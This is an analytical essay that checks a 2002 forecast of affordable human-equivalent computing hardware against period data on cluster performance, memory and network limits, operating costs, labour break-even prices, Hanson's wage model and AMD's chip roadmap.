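Brown's most damaging objection was to the figure of 1.7875 Gflop/s. Eder had rated the processor by how quickly it could complete instructions under ideal conditions, then attached a lot of relatively slow memory to it. Brown thought this memory would cut the speed by a factor of four or more in a real application.

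A processor can calculate only with numbers it has already fetched. It can run close to its peak speed when a program's data fit in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Most large programs need far more data than the cache holds, so the processor has to fetch the rest from main memory and is often idle until it arrives.

Brown gave no calculation, but three physicists had published a suitable one a few weeks earlier. Fodor, Katz and Papp (2002), in *Better than $1/Mflops sustained*, described a cluster of 137 PCs at Eötvös University in Budapest. They had built it for lattice QCD, which calculates the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. Their machine sustained only 12 to 18 per cent of its nominal speed on large problems, and they explained most of the loss with a formula:

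**sustained speed = 1 ÷ (1/P + F/B)**

P is the processor's peak speed, B is the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, and F is the number of bytes the program fetches for each operation. The first term in the brackets is the time an operation takes and the second is the time needed to fetch its data, assuming the two happen in turn. The Budapest processors had a P of 6.8 Gflop/s and a B of 3.2 GB per second. F was 1.27 bytes for Wilson quarks and 1.81 for staggered quarks, two ways of representing quarks on a grid. A node could therefore sustain at most about 1.8 Gflop/s with Wilson quarks and 1.4 with staggered quarks. Fetching data took up about three-quarters of the time, so a faster processor would have made little difference.

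PC133 memory delivers eight bytes up to 133 million times a second, or 1.06 GB per second. With Eder's 1.7875 Gflop/s as P, the same formula gives his node a limit of 0.57 Gflop/s on the Wilson program and 0.44 on the staggered one. These are reductions by factors of 3.1 and 4.0, so Brown's guess was good for programs of this kind. A skilled programmer could recover some of the loss by having the processor fetch the next data while it worked on the data it already had. The limit would then be B/F, which is 0.84 Gflop/s for the Wilson program and 0.59 for the staggered one.

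Measurements on AMD's own processors are consistent with this. Gottlieb compared 500 MHz and 600 MHz Athlons, close relatives of the Duron, with memory of the same speed. On a problem small enough to fit in the cache, the faster chip was about 20 per cent faster, matching the difference in clock speed. On larger problems it was only 5 per cent faster.

Even without much traffic to memory, 1.375 operations per cycle was hard to reach. Warren and colleagues timed the inner loop of their gravity program on a 1.2 GHz Athlon and got 351 or 614 Mflop/s (0.3 or 0.5 operations per cycle), depending on how the program calculated square roots. In an article published by USENIX, Brown had guessed that two 1.33 GHz Athlons could replace his home cluster, which ran at 500 to 600 Mflop/s in total. That implies at least 250 to 300 Mflop/s each, about a sixth of what Eder expected from a Duron at nearly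 the same clock rate. This passing remark helps to explain why Brown thought Eder's figure was so far from his own experience.

Still, Eder had not simply quoted a theoretical peak. His figure can be compared with those for KLAT2, a cluster of 64 Athlons at the University of Kentucky. The university's *Frequently Asked Questions about KLAT2* gives the cluster's theoretical speed as 179 Gflop/s for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and 89 Gflop/s for 64-bit or 80-bit numbers, which hold more than twice as many. On the same page, the builders called these the "theoretical we-will-never-see-that numbers". The two speeds assume that each 700 MHz processor performs four and two operations per cycle, respectively.

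On Linpack, the equation-solving test, KLAT2 sustained 64.5 Gflop/s with 32-bit numbers and 22.8 Gflop/s with the longer ones, or 1.44 and 0.51 operations per cycle. Eder's figure of 1.375 is slightly below the 32-bit result. His speed was therefore attainable if the program suited the hardware, programmers had rewritten its core by hand for AMD's special instructions, and seven digits were enough. With the longer numbers, his figure was nearly three times too high.

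### Whether flop/s were the right thing to count

Brown also doubted that floating-point speed mattered most for artificial intelligence. He thought the speed of whole-number (integer) calculations might be just as relevant, but conceded that nobody could settle the question without a real artificial intelligence to test.

Members of SL4 made a similar point in their January 2004 discussion. Marcos Guillen expected the programs they had in mind to use mostly 8-bit operations, which would make the Linpack test almost meaningless because it uses 64-bit numbers. Rogers agreed, describing Linpack as an extremely narrow test of how well a processor handles the long runs of multiplications and additions found in signal processing. His example was a cluster of Apple G5 processors at Virginia Tech that had just come third in the world on Linpack. He wrote that AMD's Opteron processors ran most programs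 faster than the G5 at the same clock rate, but the G5 had instructions that happened to suit the test. By Calvin University's figures, the cluster cost about $465 per Gflop/s, but a buyer with a different program could not have expected that price.

The Space Simulator's builders, Warren and colleagues, had already measured how Linpack differs from other tests. They ran a range of tests on a node with its memory slowed to 60 per cent of normal speed, then with the memory restored and the processor slowed to 75 per cent. With slow memory, Linpack still ran at 87 per cent of its normal speed, but MG, a test that solves equations on a series of grids, fell to 60 per cent. With the slow processor, Linpack fell to 79 per cent and MG to 94. Linpack mostly measures the processor, while many scientific programs depend more on memory, so a cluster's price per gigaflop will usually be lower on Linpack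 than on the work its owner wants done.

Rogers advised that "the best benchmark is your own code". Los Alamos and Kentucky followed this advice and reached opposite conclusions about Eder's choice of manufacturer. Kentucky's builders preferred AMD because its chips gave them the best performance for the price, but the astrophysics programs at Los Alamos ran faster on Intel chips than on AMD chips of similar price. Nobody could follow the advice for a machine that would think like a person, because the code for such a machine did not exist.

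This uncertainty could have helped Eder as well as hurt him. Both the Athlon and the Pentium 4 could do twice as many 32-bit operations per cycle as 64-bit ones. If Guillen was right that 8-bit arithmetic would do, each dollar's worth of hardware might have done more useful work than any flop/s figure suggested, provided that memory could keep up. Guillen had recommended less memory at a higher speed, but Rogers answered that many programs needed memory that was both large and fast, and that he would rather give up some processor speed.

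### The network

Eder's rule leaves out how fast the nodes must communicate, which Brown thought might matter more than the speed of the processors, memory or disks. Theories of intelligence modelled on neurons suggest that information from many parts of the brain has to come together. A program that worked this way would probably be what Brown called a tightly coupled problem, in which the nodes must keep exchanging results and none can run far ahead of the others. The network would then determine how much of each processor's speed the program could use.

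He recognized that this was hard to express as a price per Gflop/s. A network has a bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and a latency (how long a short message takes to arrive), and a program may need one more than the other. Networks were also improving more slowly than processors, so the problem would get worse. Rogers thought latency was usually harder to fix. In his view, few programs that outgrew ordinary Ethernet needed only more bandwidth, so a faster grade of Ethernet would rarely help much.

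Eder allowed $100 per node for four network cards, wiring and hubs. At that price, each card presumably carried the usual 100 million bits (100 Mbit) per second. *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD*, by Lippert, gave a rule of thumb that many scientific programs need 1,000 Mbit per second for each GHz of clock speed. By that rule, Eder's 1.3 GHz node would need 1,300 Mbit per second, more than three times what its four cards could carry.

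A comparison with the brain makes the shortage look worse. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁴ signals crossing synapses each second is about 1.8 billion per second for each of 56,000 nodes. If every signal had to travel from one node to another, a node's four 100 Mbit cards could carry less than a quarter of a bit per signal. A program could avoid much of this traffic by keeping closely connected groups of neurons on the same node, or by replacing them with something more compact, as Moravec proposed. As Brown points out, how much it could avoid depends on the program.

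Eder's figure of $100 per node for networking was realistic for a small cluster. KLAT2's network, which also had four 100 Mbit cards per node, cost just over $8,000, or about $125 for each of its 64 working nodes. Its builders used a new wiring plan that allowed for cheap switches, though they regretted their choice of model when 60 per cent of the switches failed within a month or so. The Space Simulator's network was ten times as fast on each link and cost $728 per node, 44 per cent of the cost of the whole machine. Networking at that price would have raised the cost of Eder's node from $397 to about $750 per Gflop/s.

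Specialized networks such as Myrinet, which had much lower latency, cost even more. Lippert put their cost in 2003 at about $1,400 per node, more than the rest of the node. At that price, Eder's cluster would have cost $112 million even if the processors ran at the full speed he assumed.

It is also doubtful whether anyone could have connected 56,000 nodes to work on one problem. The links between the Space Simulator's switches limited the performance of programs that used more than about 256 processors. According to Fermilab's *Cluster Price/Performance Trends*, management software limited InfiniBand, one of the fastest networks on sale in early 2004, to around a thousand nodes in practice. A lattice calculation can partly avoid the difficulty, because each node exchanges data only with its neighbours on the grid. The Budapest cluster therefore used direct cables between neighbouring nodes.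 Fodor, Katz and Papp reported in *A scalable PC-based parallel computer for lattice QCD* that it lost only 5 to 10 per cent of its speed compared with Myrinet. If Brown was right about intelligence, a thinking machine could not use this method.

### What working clusters cost

KLAT2 was running almost two years before Eder's message. A press release from the University of Kentucky (2000) values its processors, which AMD had donated, at $13,000. The network cost $8,000 and everything else about $20,000, including pizza and soda for the student volunteers who assembled the machine. Dividing the total by the speed measured on 32-bit Linpack gives the $640 per Gflop/s that the University of Kentucky later quoted. With higher-precision numbers, the cost was about $1,800 per Gflop/s.

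In one respect, Eder's $397 seems conservative compared with KLAT2's price, since hardware had become much cheaper in the meantime. But KLAT2's builders had saved money on the parts that made up most of Eder's price. The University of Kentucky's *KLAT2's ScaLAPACK Numbers* lists 128 MB of memory in each node and no hard disk. The builders had also optimized the machine for 32-bit arithmetic, and learned only after submitting their result that the official list of the world's fastest computers accepted only 64-bit results.

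The Budapest cluster is the closest comparison in time. In February 2002 a node cost $755, including its share of the network and the cooling system. By April, the month after Eder's message, the price had dropped to $553. Fodor and colleagues calculated that this bought lattice computing at about $700 per Gflop/s for Wilson quarks and $1,000 for staggered quarks. These prices are for 32-bit numbers and roughly double for 64-bit numbers. Like Eder, the physicists took their prices from Pricewatch, but they divided by the speed of a complete physics program running across many nodes. Dividing by the nominal speed of 6.8 Gflop/s per node would have given $81 per Gflop/s, a fifth of Eder's price.

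Much of the low cost came from programming. The group took a standard physics program and rewrote its core for the Pentium 4's special instructions, which doubled the speed. Rearranging the data in memory doubled it again. Gottlieb, who had used no such hand-written code on his PCs, put the cost of clusters with ordinary Ethernet at between $7,000 and $19,000 per Gflop/s in October 2000. Cheaper parts explain some of the difference, but the price per sustained Gflop/s also depends partly on how well the code is written.

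The Space Simulator cost $483,855, and its price per Gflop/s varied widely with the program it ran. At peak speed, the price would have been $325 per Gflop/s. On Linpack, after some tuning, Warren and colleagues got $639, and they believed theirs was the first machine among the world's top 500 to cost less than $1 per Mflop/s on that test. Their gravity program reached 180 Gflop/s, at a price of $2,700 per Gflop/s, more than eight times the price at peak speed. In a typical day's production run, which used 250 of the processors and saved results to disk, the price was about $3,700.

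Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, paid more than the Budapest group for the same kind of calculation. Its cluster of October 2002 had 128 nodes at $3,200 each, with Myrinet networking, and sustained 780 Mflop/s per node. Fermilab's price of $4.10 per Mflop/s, or $4,100 per Gflop/s, may be too low. The laboratory's benchmarks show a speed close to 780 Mflop/s for a single node working alone, but only 588 Mflop/s per node when all 128 worked together, which would raise the price to $5,400 per Gflop/s.

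By the middle of 2003, Lippert thought the price of clusters for lattice physics had just fallen below $1 per sustained Mflop/s. His own parts list for a 512-processor cluster, also based on Pricewatch prices, came to about $970 per Gflop/s with 64-bit numbers. Lippert was a specialist designing a cluster on paper for a program he knew well, yet more than a year after Eder's message he still expected to pay more than twice Eder's price, although for more precise arithmetic.

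Conventional supercomputers cost far more per Gflop/s. According to the University of Kentucky's press release, the latest ones cost close to $10,000 per Gflop/s in 2000. At that rate, Eder's 100 TFlop/s would have cost $1 billion. The quotes Gottlieb collected from manufacturers in 1999 and 2000 worked out to between $91,000 and $480,000 per Gflop/s on his lattice program. These prices fit Bell's view that clusters of standard parts gave 10 to 100 times as much performance for the money.

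The expensive machines also ran well below their peak speed on real work. In July 2002 the main computer at the US Department of Energy's NERSC centre had a peak of 5 TFlop/s, according to *Five Trends* (Simon, 2002). It reached 3.05 TFlop/s on Linpack but only 0.358 TFlop/s, or 7 per cent of the peak, on the centre's "worst case" measure of sustained performance.

### The $39.7 million at sustained speed

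The 100 TFlop/s that Eder compared his cluster with probably comes from Moravec's estimate, which counts executed instructions. A processor executes none while it waits for memory, so the cluster would have to sustain 100 TFlop/s on its program, and the price should be based on sustained speed.

The table shows what 100 TFlop/s would cost at the prices above. The last column shows how many times performance per dollar would have to double to bring that cost down to Eder's $3 million. The prices date from different years, and none of the clusters could have grown to this size at a constant price per node.

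| Basis of the price | Date of prices | Price per Gflop/s | Cost of 100 TFlop/s | Doublings to $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eder's node at the speed he assumed | March 2002 | $397 | $39.7 million | 3.7 |
| Eder's node at a quarter of that speed (Brown) | March 2002 | $1,590 | $159 million | 5.7 |
| KLAT2, Linpack, 32-bit | May 2000 | $640 | $64 million | 4.4 |
| KLAT2, Linpack, 64/80-bit | May 2000 | $1,800 | $180 million | 5.9 |
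| Budapest cluster, lattice physics, 32-bit | April 2002 | $700–1,000 | $70–100 million | 4.5–5.1 |
| Space Simulator, Linpack | September 2002 | $639 | $64 million | 4.4 |
| Space Simulator, gravity program | September 2002 | $2,700 | $270 million | 6.5 |
| Fermilab cluster, lattice physics | October 2002 | $4,100 | $410 million | 7.1 |
| Conventional supercomputer (University of Kentucky) | 2000 | $10,000 | $1 billion | 8.4 |

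The Budapest figures are the best guide to what Eder's money would have bought, since they come from the same spring and the same price lists. They suggest he understated the cost by a factor of about two for a well-tuned program that communicated only between neighbours. Brown's factor of four is more realistic for the parts Eder chose, because their memory was slow. At one doubling every 13 months, the pace his forecast implied, these corrections would delay the crossover by about 13 to 26 months. The prices for the gravity program and the Fermilab cluster indicate that a program with more demanding communication could have delayed it further.

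## The price at which a machine would undercut a professional

Every count of doublings above ends at $3 million, so a mistake in that figure shifts the date just as a mistake in the hardware price does. Eder gave its three ingredients in one sentence of his March 2002 message. A technical professional costs an employer $120,000 a year in total, a computer can put in five times as many productive hours as an average person, and the hardware has five years to pay for itself:

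**$120,000 × 5 × 5 = $3 million**

One machine would therefore do the work of five professionals and save their employer $600,000 a year. If the machine cost exactly $3 million, the employer would get the money back after five years and earn nothing on it.

### What an hour of professional work cost

American programmers earned an average of $63,690 in 2002, and engineers who wrote systems software earned $75,840, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2002 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Electrical engineers earned $70,480, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

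Employers also pay for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2002) put the full cost of professional staff in private industry at $38.87 per hour worked in March 2002, the month of Eder's message. This included $28.86 in wages and $3.27 in paid leave. A salary covers both, so the other costs added about 21 per cent to it. Adding 21 per cent to the salaries above gives $77,000 for a programmer and $92,000 for a systems software engineer.

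Eder's $120,000 is $28,000 to $43,000 higher. He called it a "total cost", so he presumably meant to include office space, equipment and management. Some employers put these overheads much higher. In *The Bladed Beowulf*, Feng, Warren and Weigle counted $100 for each hour that Los Alamos staff spent looking after a cluster, which they described as what the institution ultimately pays rather than what the employee receives. That comes to about $187,000 over a working year.

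The fivefold advantage in hours assumes a machine that never stops. A fifth of the 8,760 hours in a year is 1,752, or roughly 50 weeks of 35 hours. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for wages and leave imply that a professional with 2,080 paid hours a year worked about 1,870 of them, so the machine's advantage would be 4.7 and the break-even price $2.8 million. But five is a fair round number, because Eder wrote of "productive" hours and few people are productive for every hour they spend at work.

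A machine that runs nonstop for five years works 43,800 hours, so the break-even price is 43,800 times the hourly cost of human work. Eder's $3 million corresponds to human work at $68.50 an hour.

| Worker | Cost per hour worked | Break-even price over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Service occupations, private industry (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $10.95 | $0.5 million |
| All private industry (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $21.71 | $1.0 million |
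| Professional staff, private industry (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | $38.87 | $1.7 million |
| Systems software engineer, salary plus 21 per cent | about $49 | $2.1 million |
| Eder's technical professional | $68.50 | $3.0 million |
| Staff at Los Alamos, with overheads (Feng and colleagues) | $100 | $4.4 million |

Eder's figure is in the middle of the range for professionals, which spans only 1.4 doublings. His choice of a professional as the comparison mattered more, because the same hardware would have had to become three times cheaper to undercut the average worker in private industry.

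### Failures

Feng and colleagues assumed that one of a cluster's 24 nodes would fail every two months and take four hours to repair, as in one of their more reliable clusters. That amounts to only a day of downtime a year. An older 128-processor cluster at Los Alamos failed every week and took up to a day to fix, according to Feng in *Making a case for Efficient Supercomputing*.

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Eder's estimate requires 56,000 nodes, and a cluster of that size would have had a failure every 38 minutes at the better of these two rates and every 23 minutes at the worse. If each failure had stopped the whole machine for four hours, it would almost never have run. A thinking program would have needed to carry on without the lost nodes, or to save its state every few minutes and restart from the last save.

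These rates may be too pessimistic for a cooled machine room. The Los Alamos clusters ran in hot surroundings, and Feng reported that failures double with every 10 °C rise in temperature. But cooling a room is one of the costs Eder left out.

### Five years of useful life

Five years is a long life for a cluster. Feng and colleagues assumed four, which would lower the break-even price to $2.4 million.

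Brown (2004), in *$2500 cluster. What it's good for?*, worked out when an old cluster node stops being worth the electricity it uses. He assumed that a node costs $1,000 to buy and $100 a year to power, and that the speed available for $1,000 doubles every 18 months. After a little over five years, one new node does the work of 11 old ones. Buying the new node and powering it for a year then costs $1,100, the same as powering the 11 old ones, so from that point it is cheaper to throw the old nodes away. Brown put this point between the fourth and sixth years, since chip speed rises in jumps. He considered it an upper limit, because a program rarely runs 11 times as fast on 11 nodes as on one, and repairs become harder after the third year, when most extended warranties end.

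Eder's five years is therefore close to the longest anyone would want to keep the machine. If prices halved every 18 months, a new machine of the same speed would by then cost a tenth as much. The owner would have recovered $3 million and would own hardware worth at most $300,000.

### Electricity

The calculation's largest omission is the cost of running the machine. Brown estimated that a typical node used about 100 watts, and Feng and colleagues estimated 85 watts for one with a Pentium 4. At 100 watts each, 56,000 nodes would draw 5.6 megawatts and use 49 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average price for American industry in 2002, the electricity would cost about $2.5 million a year.

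The machine would have replaced only $600,000 of labour. In March 2002 it would have lost nearly $2 million a year even if the hardware had been free.

Cooling would have raised the electricity bill. Feng estimated that a conventional cluster of 240 processors could use 36 kilowatts including cooling, or 150 watts per processor. At that rate, Eder's cluster would have needed 8.4 megawatts, more than the 7 megawatts used by Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer, and the bill would have been $3.7 million.

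Feng wanted builders to use slower chips that ran cool. His own cluster, Green Destiny, had 240 such processors and took up the space of a telephone booth. He estimated that an upgraded version would reach 101 Gflop/s on the Linpack test on about 5 kilowatts. A thousand of these would have matched Eder's 100 TFlop/s, but their electricity would still have cost about $2.2 million a year.

Eder did not propose to build the machine in 2002, though, and by the time it cost $3 million it would have needed less power. Brown observed that nodes had used about 100 watts each for several years while getting faster. If the price also stayed at $710 per node, a $3 million machine would have about 4,200 nodes. Its electricity would cost $184,000 a year, or $276,000 with cooling, which leaves more than half of the $600,000.

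Feng was more pessimistic, believing that the power used by a node was doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the $184,000 would have risen to nearly $1.2 million in four years, twice the value of the labour saved. He probably overstated the trend. Intel figures that he and his colleagues reproduced show processor power rising from 1 watt in 1985 to 75 watts in 2001, which is a doubling about every two and a half years.

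### Staff and space

A project page from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) distinguishes between the fastest supercomputer a buyer can afford to buy and the fastest one a buyer can afford to own, a difference due mostly to the cost of staff.

According to Jim Gray's *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Google had 25 operations staff for 10,000 servers in 2002, or one for every 400. Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, considered this exceptionally lean. Other companies told him that they needed one administrator for every 100 servers and another for every terabyte of data. At one administrator per terabyte, the disks in Eder's cluster would have required about 9,000 administrators.

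The table compares the yearly costs of Eder's cluster in 2002 with those of a $3 million cluster of 4,200 faster nodes. It uses Eder's figure of $120,000 for each employee. The rent is based on figures from Feng and colleagues, who allowed 20 square feet for a 24-node cluster at $100 per square foot.

| Yearly cost | 56,000 nodes | 4,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling, 150 watts per node | $3.7 million | $0.28 million |
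| Space | $4.7 million | $0.35 million |
| Staff at Google's ratio | $17 million (140 people) | $1.3 million (10 or 11 people) |
| Staff at one per 100 servers | $67 million (560 people) | $5.0 million (42 people) |
| Labour replaced | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

Even a $3 million machine, with staffing as lean as Google's, would have needed ten or eleven people to run it and done the work of five. Electricity, cooling and rent alone would have used up the whole saving. A machine as able as a professional could perhaps have taken over some of its own administration, but somebody would still have had to replace broken parts.

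These costs depend on the number of nodes, so faster nodes reduce them. Spread over five years, a $710 node costs $142 a year to buy, $66 to power and cool, and $83 to house. With $600,000 a year to spend, an employer could afford about 2,060 nodes, which would cost $1.5 million to buy. One operator for every 400 nodes adds $300 a year per node. The employer could then afford only about 1,000 nodes, which would cost $0.7 million to buy, and each would have to be 55 times as fast as Eder's. That speed is 5.8 doublings away instead of 3.7.

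General estimates from the period suggest a similar correction. Gray wrote that hardware made up less than half the total cost of computing, and that some people put its share below 10 per cent. Brown thought that four years of infrastructure and administration would probably cost at least as much as a cluster's hardware. For a 24-node Athlon cluster at Los Alamos, Feng and colleagues listed a purchase price of $15,000 and a four-year total of $99,000, of which $60,000 was for administration.

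That last ratio is a poor guide to a large cluster, since looking after 1,000 identical nodes doesn't take 40 times as much work as looking after 24. In a later cost model for very large data centres, Hamilton left out administration because it was relatively small. Servers were the largest expense, and power accounted for 23 per cent. A human-equivalent machine in a data centre of that size might have cost closer to Eder's $3 million, but its owner would have needed many such machines, or a lot of other computing work, to fill the data centre.

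A buyer could also have paid more for hardware that needed less attention. Feng and colleagues reported that their cluster of cool-running processors cost $26,000 to buy, and they expected it to cost $35,000 in total over four years. They called its performance comparable with that of processors running at similar clock speeds. In their own tests, however, a 1.2 GHz Athlon was about three times as fast as their chosen processor, which would cancel the saving for anyone who needed a fixed amount of computing.

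Eder's calculation does not count the saving a machine would have offered on recruitment and training. An employer has to find and train each professional separately, while a trained program can be copied. Moravec pointed out that each customer's copy of a speech-recognition program was "born" fully educated, however long its makers had taken to train it.

### Interest and falling prices

Eder's $3 million figure also leaves out the cost of capital and the hardware's depreciation. The two corrections below, which are not Eder's, start from his saving of $600,000 a year and exclude running costs.

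An employer who spends $3 million today gets it back over five years through savings of $600,000 a year, but could have earned interest on the money in the meantime. At 10 per cent a year, the first year's saving is worth $545,000 today and the fifth year's $373,000. All five are worth $2.3 million, which is the most an employer who wanted a 10 per cent return could pay.

The fall in hardware prices has a larger effect. If prices halve every 18 months, they drop by 37 per cent in a year. An employer who buys the machine at once pays $3 million, while one who waits a year spends $2.5 million in total. That covers $600,000 for five professionals during the year and $1.9 million for an identical machine at the end of it. At Eder's break-even price, the employer would therefore still have done better to keep the professionals and wait.

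The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived the general rule for such a purchase. In words, it is:

**yearly cost of a machine = price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)**

A computer is worth buying once its yearly earnings cover the interest on its price plus its fall in price over the year. With interest at 10 per cent and a price fall of 37 per cent, that yearly cost is 47 per cent of the price, so earnings of $600,000 a year justify paying up to about $1.3 million. Hanson's own version uses continuous rates, which give a yearly fall of 46 per cent and a break-even price of $1.1 million. This rule replaces the five-year payback period and already includes interest, so it should not be combined with the $2.3 million figure.

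Fast progress therefore makes the hardware cheaper sooner, but it also lowers the break-even price the hardware must reach. At one doubling every 13 months, the pace Eder's forecast implies, that price falls to about $1.05 million.

Running costs come on top of this. If an employer counts 47 per cent of each node's $710 price as a yearly cost, and adds power, rent and a share of an operator, $600,000 supports about 770 nodes with a purchase price of $540,000. Eder's $39.7 million would have to halve 6.2 times to reach that price. This adds two and a half doublings to his forecast, even if his figures for the brain and the gigaflop are accepted.

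### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Moravec thought a machine that could match a person would be worth using only once it cost less than the person, and suggested a price of about $1,000 for its "brain". Eder's price is 3,000 times higher, a difference of 11.6 doublings.

Eder didn't derive the $1,000 figure, and it is hard to reconcile with his own criterion, the point at which the first well-paid jobs became vulnerable. By his method, $1,000 is the break-even price for replacing workers who cost $40 a year each. A $1,000 machine doing the work of five professionals would pay for itself in 15 hours, and at that price a person would be cheaper for hardly any mental work.

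Eder and Moravec assumed about the same amount of computing, but Eder expected affordable machines by 2006 and Moravec in the 2020s. Most of that difference comes from the price each man chose, because 11.6 doublings take between 12 and 17 years at 13 to 18 months per doubling.

Moravec also argued that the first machines fast enough to match a brain would not do human work. In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and scientists needed them for physical simulations that no other machines could run. Using one to develop an artificial human would mean giving up some of those simulations, and Moravec asked why anyone would do that when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

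This argument works for a scarce machine but is weaker for a cluster of PC parts. If one buyer wants 4,200 nodes for work on galaxies and another wants 4,200 for engineering, shops can sell to both. The second buyer has to earn back only the price of the parts.

Moravec's argument is stronger when applied to research, which he was also writing about. Eder priced a machine that already had the right program. To write that program, researchers would have to run many unsuccessful versions on hardware of about the same power, without saving a professional's salary to offset the cost. A laboratory can afford this much more easily on a $1,000 machine than on a $3 million one. Moravec concluded that artificial intelligence research had to wait for computing power to become cheaper. If he was right, a machine could reach Eder's break-even price years before anyone could afford to develop its software.

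### When wages move too

Eder treated the professional's $120,000 as fixed. That is reasonable for one employer buying one machine, but if many employers do the same, they change what professionals can earn. Hanson's paper is about this effect. His simplest model treats the output of the whole economy as a product of its inputs:

**Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ**

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents set how much each input contributes. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a rise in any of them makes the others more valuable. Cheaper computers therefore raise the value of an hour's work as long as they only help people do their jobs. Economists call computers used this way complements to labour.

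A machine intelligent enough to do a person's job is different because it counts as labour, so Hanson writes L as the sum of human workers and intelligent machines. Investors build no intelligent machines while a worker's wage is below the yearly cost of a computer, as given by the rule above, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the wage reaches that cost, investors add enough machines to keep the two equal. Wages then fall at the same rate as the cost of computers.

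Hanson made rough assumptions that computer prices halve every two years, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improves by 1 per cent a year. In the model, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before intelligent machines arrive, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months, because investors can add to the workforce as fast as they can build computers.

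Wage growth before the crossover has little effect on Eder's benchmark. With Hanson's numbers, wages grow by 2.8 per cent a year, so a professional who cost $120,000 in 2002 would cost about $134,000 by 2006, and the break-even price would rise from $3 million to $3.4 million.

The effect is large after the crossover. If wages halve every two years, the professional costs $60,000 after two years and about $21,000 after five. A machine bought at the start then saves its owner $1.4 million over the five years, instead of the $3 million it would save if wages stayed constant, because the human labour it replaces keeps getting cheaper. This loss is the fall in hardware value measured in wages, so the two should not be added together. But it shows that even an owner who never means to sell the machine bears the loss.

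Hanson warned that wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, though they could keep rising if customers specially valued being served by a human. He noted that even if wages collapsed, people's incomes could rise rapidly if they kept a constant share of the economy's capital, including the intelligent machines.

In the simplest model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson thought this unrealistic and then used a version with a continuous range of jobs, in which people have a larger advantage over computers in some than in others. Computers first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest and move up the range as they get cheaper, so they undercut people in different occupations at different times. This could still happen quickly. In one example, the human advantage is three times as great in a job three-quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter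 of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years.

A final version of Hanson's model counts hardware separately from software, and people separately from their education. Hanson assumed that people have the greatest advantage in jobs that depend most on education or software, because people bring more general knowledge to those jobs. In this model, technical professionals would be among the last workers to be undercut. Eder expected them to be among the first, because he assumed that a machine would be equally good at everything and that its owner would put it to the best-paid work. Hanson also assumed that only hardware gets cheaper especially fast, while software costs as much as other capital. The more a job depends on software, the less a cheaper gigaflop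 reduces the cost of having a machine do it.

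## Projecting the date of the crossover

Given the computing a brain needs, the price of a gigaflop and the break-even price, the projected crossover date depends only on how quickly performance per dollar doubles. On Eder's figures, performance per dollar had to increase by a factor of 13.2, or 3.7 doublings, to reach the crossover.

Eder's one stated reason for expecting the gap to close within four years was that the chip maker AMD planned to produce chips with 65-nanometre features by 2006, which "should lead to a 20x reduction in cost". A 20-fold reduction over four years means the cost halves every 11 months. At that pace, human-equivalent hardware would have reached $3 million in August 2005 and $2 million by March 2006, so Eder's forecast had a margin of about seven months.

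### AMD's plan

Chip makers name each manufacturing generation after a feature size in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Eder was probably thinking of an announcement made eight weeks before his message. AMD and the contract manufacturer UMC planned a joint plant in Singapore, to start commercial production at 65 nm in mid-2005 (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). The plant would cut chips from silicon wafers 300 mm across instead of the usual 200 mm. According to IT World Canada's *AMD, UMC partner on Singapore wafer fab*, the companies said that larger wafers could lower manufacturing costs by about a third.

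*AMD To Build Fab With UMC*, an article on a site for PC hobbyists, pointed out that AMD was still at 180 nm and only beginning to move to 130 nm, which put the new plant three generations ahead. Full production would take longer still. The industry's 2001 roadmap was also slower than AMD's forecast. According to an account in Semiconductor Digest, it gave 2004 for the 90 nm generation and 2007 for 65 nm, a year after Eder's deadline. Such schedules could also slip. In April 2005 Mattox, in *New Dollars per GFLOPS Record*, suspected that industry-wide trouble with 90 nm chips had slowed the fall in cluster prices.

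Eder did not say where the factor of 20 came from, but it can be reproduced. The roadmap, ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), assumed that the number of transistors on a processor doubles with each generation, so three generations give a factor of eight. If larger wafers cut the cost by a third, a dollar buys 12 times as many transistors, and if those transistors also run 1.7 times as fast, it buys 20 times as much computing. This assumes that designers turn every extra transistor into useful arithmetic, and that a given area of silicon gets no more expensive to process as the features shrink.

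### Objections from people who knew chips

Christoph Wasshuber, writing to the Beowulf list from Texas Instruments, rejected the second assumption. He wrote that the tools for making finer features cost more, and that larger wafers would save money whatever the feature size. He also took 65 nm to mean the gate length, the length of the part of a transistor that switches the current, and said that production had already reached about 100 nm. The area of a chip depends on the pitch, the distance between repeated lines in its pattern, which was about 300 nm. He expected costs to fall by a factor of two to five at most by 2006. Over four years, those factors correspond to doubling times of 48 and 21 months.

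Wasshuber had misunderstood the 65 in AMD's plan. Phillip Matz replied that AMD's 130 nm generation already had gates 65 nm long, so the number had to be the name of a generation. Matz thought the 20-fold saving applied to the same chip made with newer technology. He explained that a chip that would measure 80 square millimetres and cost $60 in 2006 would take up 320 square millimetres with the technology of 2002, and would cost 20 times as much to make. He wrote that comparing an 80 square millimetre chip made in 2002 with one of the same size made in 2006 was an entirely different thing.

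He did not say why a chip with four times the area should cost 20 times as much. The reason is probably that a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. If a wafer has two randomly scattered flaws in every three square centimetres, they spoil about 41 per cent of the small chips and 88 per cent of the large ones. Each working large chip then costs about 20 times as much as a working small one.

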